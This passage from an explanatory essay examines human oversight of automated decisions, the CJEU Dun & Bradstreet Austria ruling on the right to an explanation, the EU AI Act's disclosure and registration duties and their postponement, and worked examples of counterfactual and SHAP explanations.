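Telling people about a human reviewer can have a similar effect. Henning and Langenbach cite earlier work in which more human oversight made automated public decisions seem fairer. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* reports on a survey about permit applications. Human involvement helped, but the system's cost and accuracy seemed to influence respondents more than human involvement or transparency did. That is encouraging for Green's proposal because it suggests people care about measured performance when somebody gives them the figures, though a real agency would also have to persuade them that the figures were true.

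### Trust that does not depend on quality

A rise in trust is not evidence that a system deserves it, and the empty reason is the clearest example. The sentence about applicable regulations would fit equally well in a letter from an excellent system and in one from a system that chose at random. If it raises trust in both, people can't use the increase to tell which system they are dealing with.

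A reviewer can have the same effect. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI, "DocBot", to plan treatment, but only one has doctors review the plans. Patients may trust that hospital more because they assume a doctor can explain a plan, correct it or answer for it. But the doctor may be unable to explain DocBot's output or may lack the authority to change it.

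In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) writes that AI's value depends on whether people rely on it appropriately. To test whether disclosure helps them do so, experimenters have to vary the quality of the system as well as the wording of the disclosure. Good disclosure would raise trust in the better system and lower it in the worse one.

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), ran an online experiment close to this design for *Credit where credit is due* (2025). Participants judged credit decisions, in some of which the algorithm had used incorrect data about the applicant or flawed logic. *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the Australian finance industry group AFIA, reports that listing the data the AI had used made it harder for people to spot incorrect data but helped them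 challenge flawed logic. Transparency also raised people's confidence, so an explanation could leave them more confident but less able to find a mistake in their own data.

### What an overseer needs

In 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to work out what else an agency has to provide if explanations are not enough. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out the result in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe, so appointing a reviewer does not count as success by itself.

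Their framework separates monitoring from intervention. To monitor a system, people need relevant information, and they have to notice it and interpret it correctly. That takes knowledge of the subject and of how the AI tends to fail, as well as enough time and attention. Explanations can help, as can records, warnings and reliable confidence estimates. To intervene, people need authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention has to be practical. A reviewer who is allowed to reject results, but must spend an hour justifying each rejection while other files pile up, will probably reject very few.

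Reviewers who lack one thing they need for effective oversight can't easily make up for it with another. Bansal's participants had the final say and a financial reason to be accurate, but on two tasks the explanations still made the AI's mistakes more persuasive. Reviewers' knowledge can also go unused when productivity targets favour quick acceptance of AI outputs. Gaube and colleagues warn about such targets, which Robodebt had.

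A person who sees one case at a time cannot detect some faults. A radiologist can correct a single report, but someone else has to examine results over days or weeks to see whether the AI is getting worse or treating one group unfairly. Gaube and colleagues therefore want several layers of oversight, including people who can retrain or redesign the system and others who enforce legal duties. But when they applied their template to hiring, they found that dividing the work between two official overseers risked leaving neither feeling responsible.

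They also tried the template on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It exposed gaps in the oversight arrangements on paper, but these exercises did not measure whether overseers caught more errors. The framework is more useful as a list of things to test than as proof that oversight works once an agency has everything on the list.

An agency would have to repeat such tests because reviewers' attention may lapse, as Spatola worries, and because reliance on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it, as Gaube and colleagues warn. It could check for this erosion by regularly slipping cases with known errors into the ordinary workload and publishing how many its reviewers catch. It would also have to publish how often they wrongly overrule correct results, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

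## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation in Europe

Explanations did little for the reviewers in these experiments. European law gives a right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision, rather than to its reviewer. The leading case on that right began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman the courts call CK. The operator refused because an automated credit assessment by a company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk.

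CK wanted to know how the company had reached this result. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, although the operator had refused her a contract for poor credit standing.

"Equal weighting", like the "applicable regulations" in Henning and Langenbach's letters, sounds like a reason but could accompany any score, because it leaves out the value the company gave to each item. CK had grounds for suspicion only because her score contradicted the refusal.

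She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the score. The company went to court and argued that its method was a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company, because it had neither explained the score adequately nor given sufficient reasons for withholding the explanation. That ruling was final, but the company sent CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK went back to court. The city's administrative court had to specify what the company must disclose, and in February 2022 it sent a long list of questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the 2019 ruling.

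### Whether the law gave such a right at all

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their view and contest the decision.

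An explanation is not on that list. It appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation but does not create rights by itself.

Article 15 lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". That could mean a general description of how the company scores people, or an explanation of why this person got this score.

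Scholars disagreed about whether the regulation gave people a right to have a particular decision explained. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not. They based this partly on Article 13, which uses the same words for what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data. At that stage the organisation has not decided anything, so it can only describe the system in general. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to exercise their other rights.

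Much like Selbst and Powles, the Court reasoned that people cannot effectively use their right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. The judges also compared translations of the regulation. The Dutch and Portuguese versions stress that the information must be useful, while the Spanish and Polish ones stress its importance. The Court decided that these meanings apply together. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

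### What the expert wanted and what the Court required

The Vienna court had appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor in her score, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value (all ages from 25 to 30, for instance). CK could have used this information to recalculate her score.

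She still could not have known whether the company used that formula or had made it up to show her. The expert therefore also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the advisory opinion the Court received before it ruled, Richard de la Tour (2024) adds that the list was to cover at least 25 comparable people and that their data were not to be anonymised.

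The Court instead required companies to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Under paragraph 59 of the judgment, neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company must still give an explanation when its system is complex, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used.

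Under this standard, "equal weighting" was not enough. If the profile that led to the refusal differed from the one CK received, the company had to explain how it had arrived at the actual profile and why the results differed. Other parts of Article 15 also let her demand the actual profile and the data used to produce it.

The expert's list would have let CK check the explanation, whereas the Court mainly wanted her to understand it. The Court had good reason to insist on plain language, because most people would get little from a formula. But a plain explanation can be false, and if the company had sent CK a low score with an invented explanation, she could not have known. The word "actually" in the Court's standard makes a false explanation unlawful but does not help her detect one.

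The two standards are compatible. The Court ruled that a formula cannot replace an explanation, but a company may send both, and with an interpretable model the two can be nearly the same document. The standards are much harder to reconcile for a model with thousands of parameters, because any explanation that CK could read would have to leave out almost everything.

### The smallest change that reverses the result

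In paragraph 62 the Court suggested one way to explain a credit profile. The Vienna court could find it clear enough for the company to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with the computer scientist Chris Russell soon after the dispute about the GDPR began.

A computer can find such an explanation by solving an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the applicant's real data, *f(x)* the score and *T* the pass mark. Let *x′* be an altered version of the data and *d(x, x′)* a measure of how much has changed. The task is then to

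minimise *d(x, x′)* subject to *f(x′) ≥ T*.

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the applicant's data that would have got the application approved. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell looked for this change by minimising *λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)*, where *x* is the applicant's data, *x′* is the altered data, *f(x′)* is the model's score for the altered data and *y′* is the desired score. The first term penalises altered data that miss the desired score, and a larger *λ* makes that penalty heavier. The second term measures the size of the change. To compare a change in years with a change in unpaid bills, they divided each change by how much that item typically varies between people.

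The following scorecard is invented. Its pass mark is 50, and the applicant has 42 points.

| Factor | Points available | Applicant | Points received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 4 per full year, up to 20 | 2 years | 8 |
| Unpaid bills in the last three years | 30 for none, 15 for one, 0 for more | One | 15 |
| Age | 1 for each year over 18, up to 20 | 27 | 9 |
| Residents of the district who default | 20 if few, 10 if average, 0 if many | Average | 10 |

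The applicant is eight points short, and there are four true explanations for the refusal. The applicant would have passed after four years at the same address instead of two (50 points), with no unpaid bill (57), at the age of 35 (50), or in a district where few residents default (52).

Which change is smallest depends on how each factor is scaled. Suppose time at an address typically varies by four years, age by 12 years, and each of the other factors by one step. Two more years at the address are then a change of 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, eight more years of age are a change of 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67, and the other two changes are each 1. The company would tell the applicant about the time at the address. If that time typically varied by only two years, the same change would be 1, and the company would tell the applicant about age instead, even though the scorecard and the applicant were the same.

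A company could leave age out of the search because nobody can act on it, which makes sense if the explanation is meant to help the applicant pass next time. But the Court tied the right to an explanation to contesting decisions, and for that purpose advice the applicant can't act on may be the most valuable. An applicant who hears only about the unpaid bill will pay it, while one who learns that the neighbours' defaults lowered the score by ten points may ask whether the company should count them at all.

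The Court did not say how many such changes a company must report or who chooses them. It referred to how far a variation in the data would have changed the result. That wording would allow the Vienna court to ask for the effect of each factor, which in this example means all four sentences. This seems the better reading, because the applicant, if given only one of the four sentences, could not tell that age and district counted at all. A company could also use feature attribution, which divides a score among the inputs, but the Court did not discuss it.

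As with the British housing benefit flags, none of the four sentences shows how often the scorecard is wrong. If the company turned away 1,000 people, each would receive the same explanation whether 900 of them would have paid every bill or only 100. The company may not know the figure either, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have paid. To estimate it, the company would have to accept some applicants with low scores and see whether they paid.

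### Who gets to see a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was secrecy, and it had some merit. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, its secrecy gives it commercial value, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Richard de la Tour notes that Austria's Supreme Court regards scoring algorithms as trade secrets. If CK had received the full formula, a rival could have quickly obtained it. Applicants might also have used it to game the score, as some unemployed people in Poland did with the scoring rules there.

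Austrian law generally denied people access if that would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because somebody has to weigh the interests in each case and a national parliament cannot settle the result in advance. Under the regulation's preamble, trade secrets may limit access but should not lead an organisation to refuse all information.

The Court instead required a company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or to a court. The authority or court then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, including the comparison cases that the expert wanted.

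Under this procedure, an EU company cannot withhold its method from the judge, the way the company behind COMPAS did in Wisconsin. A judge or an official could put CK's data into the formula and check whether it gives the score the company reported. This simple calculation would achieve most of what the expert's list was meant to achieve.

CK herself might learn very little from it. When the Vienna court asked its questions, it had pointed out that someone who does not see the details cannot check or dispute them and has to trust whoever does. The Court also did not tell the authorities how to do the weighing, beyond citing the general principle of proportionality. An authority that favours companies could approve sparse explanations every time, and applicants would have trouble showing that they were inadequate.

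### Which decisions the right covers

The right to an explanation depends on Article 22's definition of an automated decision, which on its face leaves a large gap. Dun & Bradstreet sold a score to the phone operator, which refused CK a contract. Dun & Bradstreet could say that it had made no decision, and the operator could say that it did not know how the score worked.

The Court had closed most of this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. In Richard de la Tour's summary of the ruling, calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The agency is then responsible for the score.

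This also makes it harder to avoid the rules in the way Green described, by having an employee approve whatever the machine produces. After SCHUFA, Article 22 still applies to the agency's calculation when an employee at the phone operator nearly always follows the score. The Polish job centre clerks, who almost never overrode their system, would have struggled to deny that they drew strongly on it. However, the ruling dealt with contracts and a score that one company calculates for another, so it does not settle what happens when a public office runs its own system.

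The right does not apply when people actually weigh a score against other evidence, although Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for some of those decisions.

Austria's highest administrative court has since added the condition that a particular automated decision must have been made about the person and have affected them. In the case before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a man had asked a credit agency how it scored him. A mail-order company had looked up his score in April 2019, and a bad score could lead it to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The lower court thought this was enough, because such scores are decisive for the agency's customers. The higher court set that ruling aside in June 2026 because a possible decision was not enough, and nobody had established that one had been made about this man and had affected him.

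The condition follows from the text of the regulation, since Article 15(1)(h) refers to automated decisions, not to scores that might lead to one. It is still hard on applicants. When a shop offers only prepayment at the checkout, this may not look like a refusal, so a person may not know there was a decision to ask about. The condition also rules out asking in advance, so someone who plans to move house and wants to know how the agency would explain their score has to wait for a refusal.

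Even a complete explanation goes to only one person. The agency does not have to publish it or tell other applicants that the same factor counted against them. If CK's score turned out to rest on a mistake, the right to an explanation would not require the company to look for the same mistake in other people's scores. Cohen and colleagues want agencies to do that.

### What Austria and the EU did next

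Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the trade association for financial services. The authority warned that a general description of credit scoring would probably no longer be enough and that explanations must address the individual case. It suggested the counterfactual explanation described by the Court as one option. Companies that claimed secrecy would have to show the authority what they were protecting, and it could fine companies that failed to explain or cooperate.

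Later that year the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) ruled against KSV1870, another Austrian credit agency, after an energy supplier turned a customer down because of the agency's automated rating. It found that the agency had violated the customer's right under Article 22 by calculating the rating and passing it on, and had also failed to provide meaningful information about the logic behind it. noyb (2025), the privacy group that brought the complaint, reports that both companies had to give a comprehensible explanation. The authority also banned the agency from rating the customer in this way again without consent, which is a stronger remedy than an explanation but was also limited to one person.

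CK may still be waiting for an outcome, because the Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves the decision to the national court, and the Vienna court does not appear to have published a further ruling in her case. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports that another court has meanwhile sent the Court of Justice new questions about credit scoring and Article 22. The Court's answers may again change the boundaries it set in SCHUFA.

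The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions and make such decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Any change to Article 22's scope would also affect the right to an explanation, because Article 15(1)(h) uses that article's definition of an automated decision.

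The member states' governments seemed reluctant to accept changes to the structure of Article 22. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where those governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped them. The Council of the EU announced an agreed position on the package on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the two can start to negotiate only after that. When the proposal was new, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) expected the negotiations to take at least two to three years. The present Article 22 remains in force until they end.

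## What the EU AI Act makes public

An explanation like the one CK sought goes to only one person. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, also requires some information to be entered in a public database. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for welfare.

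Suppose a company develops an AI tool that scores applications for housing benefit, and a city buys it to help its staff decide. Under the Act, the company is the provider and the city is the deployer. A city that built its own tool would be both. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, and most of these duties now do not apply until December 2027.

### What the company tells the city

Article 13 requires the company to supply instructions for use. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the company must state in them what the tool is for, how accurate it was in testing, which measure of accuracy it used, and what could make it less accurate in practice. The company must also describe known risks to people's rights and the measures that let staff oversee the tool.

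Article 13 requires a provider to report how the tool performs for particular groups only "when appropriate", and does not define when that is, so a provider could decide that it never is. The Dutch childcare model added points for applicants without Dutch citizenship, so error rates by nationality would have been the most useful figures.

Article 14 deals with the tool's design. Staff must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its scores, overrule them and stop the tool. The company can build these measures into the tool or specify them for the city to carry out. For automation bias, Article 14 requires only that staff can "remain aware" of it, which a warning on the screen might satisfy. Article 14 doesn't expressly require a trial with real users, which is the centre of Green's proposal. A strict regulator could perhaps infer that requirement from the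 general demand for systems that people can "effectively" oversee.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the city must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In theory, this would have helped the Polish job centre clerks, whose managers sometimes forbade them to overrule the computer. The city must monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's rights, it must stop using it and inform the company and the national regulator, which the Act calls the market surveillance authority.

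### What the applicant can find out

The city must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. An applicant who is refused can then ask for an explanation under Article 86 if the refusal has legal or similarly significant effects and the applicant considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed system (European Commission, *Article 86*), so it applies even when an official weighs the score against other evidence. The GDPR right that CK used usually would not apply in that case.

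Article 86 requires the city to explain the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This covers much of what Busuioc found missing from ordinary explanations, namely what the official did with the machine's output. The article is vaguer about explaining how the tool arrived at the score. Article 13 requires the company to pass on information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable", so the city may not know.

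*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not mention challenges, but the Court of Justice read that purpose into the GDPR's "meaningful information" and could do the same with Article 86's "clear and meaningful explanations". According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, the right is likely to have limited practical effect. One reason is that Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right, so it gives way to the GDPR where the two overlap.

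### What the regulator receives

Before first using the tool, the city must assess how that use could affect fundamental rights. Article 27 requires the assessment to describe where the tool fits into the city's procedures, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how the city will implement human oversight, and how people can complain. The city then sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

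In similar cases, the city may rely on an existing assessment, including one by the company. This saves work, but some parts of an assessment are easier to reuse than others. One city's account of its reviewers is a poor guide to another's, because two cities with the same tool may have very different caseloads and managers.

The regulator can also obtain the technical documentation, which the company must keep for ten years. Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can request documents through the regulator when their work requires it, and the regulator must now respond without undue delay. An equality authority could therefore examine the housing benefit tool in far more detail than any applicant or journalist.

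### What reaches the public database

The company must register the tool in an EU database before putting it on the market, and the city must register its own use of the tool. The city may not use the tool if it finds that the company has not registered it. The European Commission's *Article 71* page states that the database is open to everyone and that its contents should be machine-readable. *Article 49*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces a recital under which access should be free and the public should be able to search by keyword.

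The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page lists what each of them has to enter. Point 12 of the company's list is "Electronic instructions for use", so for most high-risk systems the company must upload the document that contains the accuracy figures and the oversight measures. Nothing in point 12 suggests that an extract would be enough, and the same annex says "summary" elsewhere, where only a summary is required.

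For the housing benefit tool, the result looks like this:

| Item | Who must produce it | Who receives it | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use, with accuracy figures and oversight measures | Company | City and database | Yes |
| Short description of the data used and how the tool works | Company | Database | Yes |
| Declaration that the tool complies with the Act | Company | Database and regulator | Yes |
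| Technical documentation | Company | Regulator | No |
| Record that the city uses the tool | City | Database | Yes |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | City | Regulator | Only a summary of the findings |
| Data protection impact assessment, where the GDPR requires one | City | City's own files | Only a summary |
| Notice that the city uses the tool | City | Applicants | No |
| Explanation of a decision | City | The applicant who asks | No |
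| Error and override rates in the city's own use | Nobody has to calculate them for publication | – | No |

This is more information than Dutch parents or British housing benefit claimants had. An applicant could look up the tool's declared accuracy without a freedom of information request, and a researcher could download all the entries and compare them. But the full assessment contains the city's account of how its staff oversee the tool, and a summary of findings could easily leave that out.

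The Act also does not require a vote like the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city in this example would only need to register the tool, and nobody would have to invite comments on the entry.

The company may have tried the tool on real applications before selling it. The Act requires it to register such a trial, but only regulators and the Commission can see the entry unless the company agrees to make it public. Even a public entry would reveal little. *Annex II*, a copy of the registration lists from the civil liberties group Statewatch, shows that the company has to summarise its test plan and report whether the trial stopped early, but does not have to enter the results, which are the kind of evidence Green wanted published.

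### How much the accuracy figure is worth

The company chooses how to measure accuracy, and this choice can make a poor tool look good. Suppose the city receives 10,000 applications, of which 500 contain errors. The tool flags 1,000 applications, and 400 of those contain errors. It also correctly leaves 8,900 applications unflagged, so it is right in 9,300 cases and the company can declare an accuracy of 93 percent. But 600 of the 1,000 flagged applications contain no errors, and a tool that flagged none would be 95 percent accurate by the same measure.

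Under Article 15, the Commission must encourage common ways of measuring accuracy, which may eventually make this harder. Until then, a reader of the database would have to look for the share of flags that turned out to be right, which the company may not have included.

The figure also comes from the company's tests, and results in real use can be much worse, as they were after the DWP's housing benefit pilot. Under the AI Act, the test figure would go into the instructions and from there into the database. Companies must keep their entries up to date and monitor their systems after sale, so a conscientious company might correct the figure. But Annex VIII doesn't require the error rate in a particular city, and the public can't see the company's monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

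The figure also gets little outside checking. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page for a trial version of the database explains that biometric systems need a certificate from an independent assessor. The housing benefit tool would need only the company's declaration that it complies with the Act. A regulator could still demand the evidence behind the figure later, but an ordinary reader would have to trust the company.

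### Who stays out of public view

Private deployers don't have to register in the database. If a bank bought a credit scoring tool, the tool's developer would appear there, and the bank would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights and send the results to the regulator. The public would see neither the assessment nor the bank's name, unless the bank volunteered to register. Someone in CK's position could read about a scoring tool in the database without learning which companies used it.

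The database lists AI systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control in a separate section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open, according to the European Commission's *Article 49* page. This section leaves out the description of how a system works, the instructions for use and the summaries of the impact assessments, though regulators can ask for documents in other ways. The public cannot use the database to find out whether a police force has a system or how often it is wrong.

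Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a description of what a border control system looks for could help smugglers avoid it. An error rate is much less useful to them, and it matters a great deal to anyone the system has wrongly picked out. People in Detroit know how often facial recognition was wrong because the police chief admitted it. The Act would not require a European police chief to enter such a figure in a public database.

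Human oversight can also be weaker in policing and border control. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, Article 14 normally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive that rule for police and border authorities if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The public may then lack the information to judge whether one person's check is enough.

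### Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk

A company can also conclude that its system in a listed area is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The company then avoids most of the duties described above, including the duty to publish instructions, but it still has to register the system.

AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* records that a political deal in May 2026 restored mandatory registration to the amendments. The final law shortened the entries. Companies no longer have to give a short summary of why their system is not high-risk or list the countries where it is available, as the old text reproduced by Statewatch required. They now name the legal condition they rely on, such as the one about narrow tasks, and keep their reasoning in a file that regulators can request.

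The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, justifies this change as a way to cut costs, while calling registration "crucial" for public accountability. The saving seems small, because the company must still write down its assessment and the old rule asked only for a short summary of it. The loss is larger, because a journalist who doubts that a tool for sorting benefit claims performs only a narrow task can see the company's claim that it does, but not the reasoning behind it.

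### The delay and who benefits from it

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The new dates apply to the rules that define high-risk systems and the duties in Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27, but not to registration, the database or the right to an explanation. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in its overview *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands. On a literal reading, Article 86 therefore already applies. But it gives rights only against high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk does not yet apply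 to any listed use. An applicant who asked the city for an Article 86 explanation in December 2026 would probably not get one.

A system on the market before the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Private companies have no such deadline, so a bank could use an unchanged credit scoring tool indefinitely without meeting these duties.

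The Parliament and Council defend the delay mainly on practical grounds. The technical standards that tell companies how to meet the Act's requirements were late, and so were many of the national authorities that should enforce those requirements. The Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk are dated 19 May 2026, less than eleven weeks before the original deadline. Without an agreed way to measure accuracy, a company that had to declare an "appropriate level of accuracy" would have had to guess, and might have had to redo the work later. The first entries in the database would also have been hard to compare.

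According to AI Law Wiki, BEUC objected that the May deal on the amendments weakened key protections, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed chance to simplify the law further. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, advises companies not to treat the new deadlines as a reason to wait, because the duties have hardly changed and take considerable time to prepare for.

The practical argument is convincing for the design and testing of systems, but much less so for duties that need no technical standard. A city can tell applicants that it uses an AI tool, and publish a summary of its own assessment, without knowing how engineers will measure accuracy. Uncertainty about which systems are high-risk doesn't explain the delay for these duties either, since the Act lists welfare eligibility by name. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for these simpler duties and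 postponed the rest.

The exemption for older systems makes the delay longer than it looks. Under recital 39 of the amending law, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market or into service. Suppose the company sells its tool to one city in November 2027, and a second city starts using the same tool in January 2028. As long as the design stays the same, neither city has to register the tool or publish anything about it under the Act until August 2030. Companies therefore benefit from getting their systems onto the market before December 2027.

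## Matching explanation methods to the AI Act's duties

The AI Act requires explanations but does not name a method for producing them. A company with an opaque housing benefit tool would need a post-hoc method, and researchers have published more than a hundred. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) examines which widely used methods fit the Act best. It gives the methods compliance scores between 0 and 1 for three duties: explaining a decision to the person affected (Article 86), supplying instructions and enabling oversight (Articles 13 and 14), and preparing technical documentation (Article 11).

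### From legal text to a compliance score

Sovrano and colleagues used seven properties an explanation can have. Their legal expert read the AI Act's articles literally, then in light of case law, regulators' views and scholarship, and grouped the duties they contain. The team then decided which properties each duty requires.

| Property of the explanation | Explaining a decision | Instructions and oversight | Technical documentation |
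|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: names only inputs that mattered | Required | Preferable | Required |
| Faithfulness: leaves out no input that mattered | Required | Required | Required |
| Faithfulness: covers the model's full rationale | No | Within reason | Required |
| Robustness: similar cases get similar explanations | Required | Required | Required |
| Robustness: hard to manipulate | Partly | Required | Required |
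| Complexity: short | Required | No | No |
| Complexity: detailed | No | No | Required |

The researchers picked ten methods that recent surveys often discuss and rated each from 1 to 5 on every property. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and they changed every one after checking the literature. In the formula that combines the ratings, a required property counts in full, a preferable one counts three-quarters and a partly required one counts half. Faithfulness, robustness and complexity have equal weight wherever a duty requires them. Methods that explain only single decisions don't qualify for technical documentation, which has to describe the whole model before anyone uses it.

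SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the model's inputs, ranked first for all three duties. For explaining a decision, it received 5 for both required faithfulness properties, 4 for both robustness properties and 3 for brevity. Dividing these ratings by 5 gives 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.80.

| Duty | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a decision | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
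| Instructions and oversight | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | PDP, 0.65 |
| Technical documentation | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | PDP, 0.70 |

Anchors searches for a short if-then rule that almost guarantees the model's result. RuleSHAP uses SHAP to build a set of rules that imitates the model, and PDP plots how the average prediction changes with each input. Third place for explaining a decision is a tie, because the published ratings also give 0.67 to CEM and DiCE. These two methods search for small changes to the input, much like the counterfactual explanations in CK's case. LIME, which is about as well known as SHAP, comes last with 0.40.

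A high score on the seven properties covers only part of the duty. Article 86 also requires the city to explain the tool's role in the procedure, which none of the properties measures. For example, an applicant can't learn from SHAP whether the official read the file.

### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it. The software makes many altered copies of the case, for instance a patient's record with some of the symptoms removed, and runs the opaque model on each copy. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Then it fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, who introduced the method, write this as a search for the simple model *g* that minimises

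*L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)*.

Here *f* is the opaque model, *π* gives more weight to points closer to the case, *L* measures how poorly *g* approximates *f* near the case, and *Ω* penalises a complicated *g*. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

SHAP starts from a baseline, roughly the prediction the model would make with no information about a person. It then divides the difference between the baseline and the actual prediction among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for this division from game theory, where Shapley values determine each member's share of a group's winnings.

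The following tool is invented and simple enough to calculate by hand. It scores the risk that a housing benefit application contains an error as

10 + 5 × moves + 2 × moves × jobs + 6 × missing documents.

An applicant who has recently moved three times and held four jobs, and whose file lacks one document, scores 10 + 15 + 24 + 6 = 55. The baseline applicant, with one move, one job and no missing documents, scores 17. SHAP has to divide the 38-point difference.

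One way is to change the inputs from the baseline to the applicant's values one at a time and record how much each change adds. But the amount depends on the order. Changing the moves first raises the score by 14 points, from 17 to 31, while changing them after the jobs raises it by 26, from 23 to 49. SHAP therefore averages each input's contribution over all possible orders.

| Order of the changes | Moves add | Jobs add | Missing document adds |
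|---|---|---|---|
| Moves, jobs, document | 14 | 18 | 6 |
| Moves, document, jobs | 14 | 18 | 6 |
| Jobs, moves, document | 26 | 6 | 6 |
| Jobs, document, moves | 26 | 6 | 6 |
| Document, moves, jobs | 14 | 18 | 6 |
| Document, jobs, moves | 26 | 6 | 6 |
| **Average** | **20** | **12** | **6** |

The three contributions add up to 20 + 12 + 6 = 38, exactly the difference from the baseline. The general formula for the contribution of input *i* is

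*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*.

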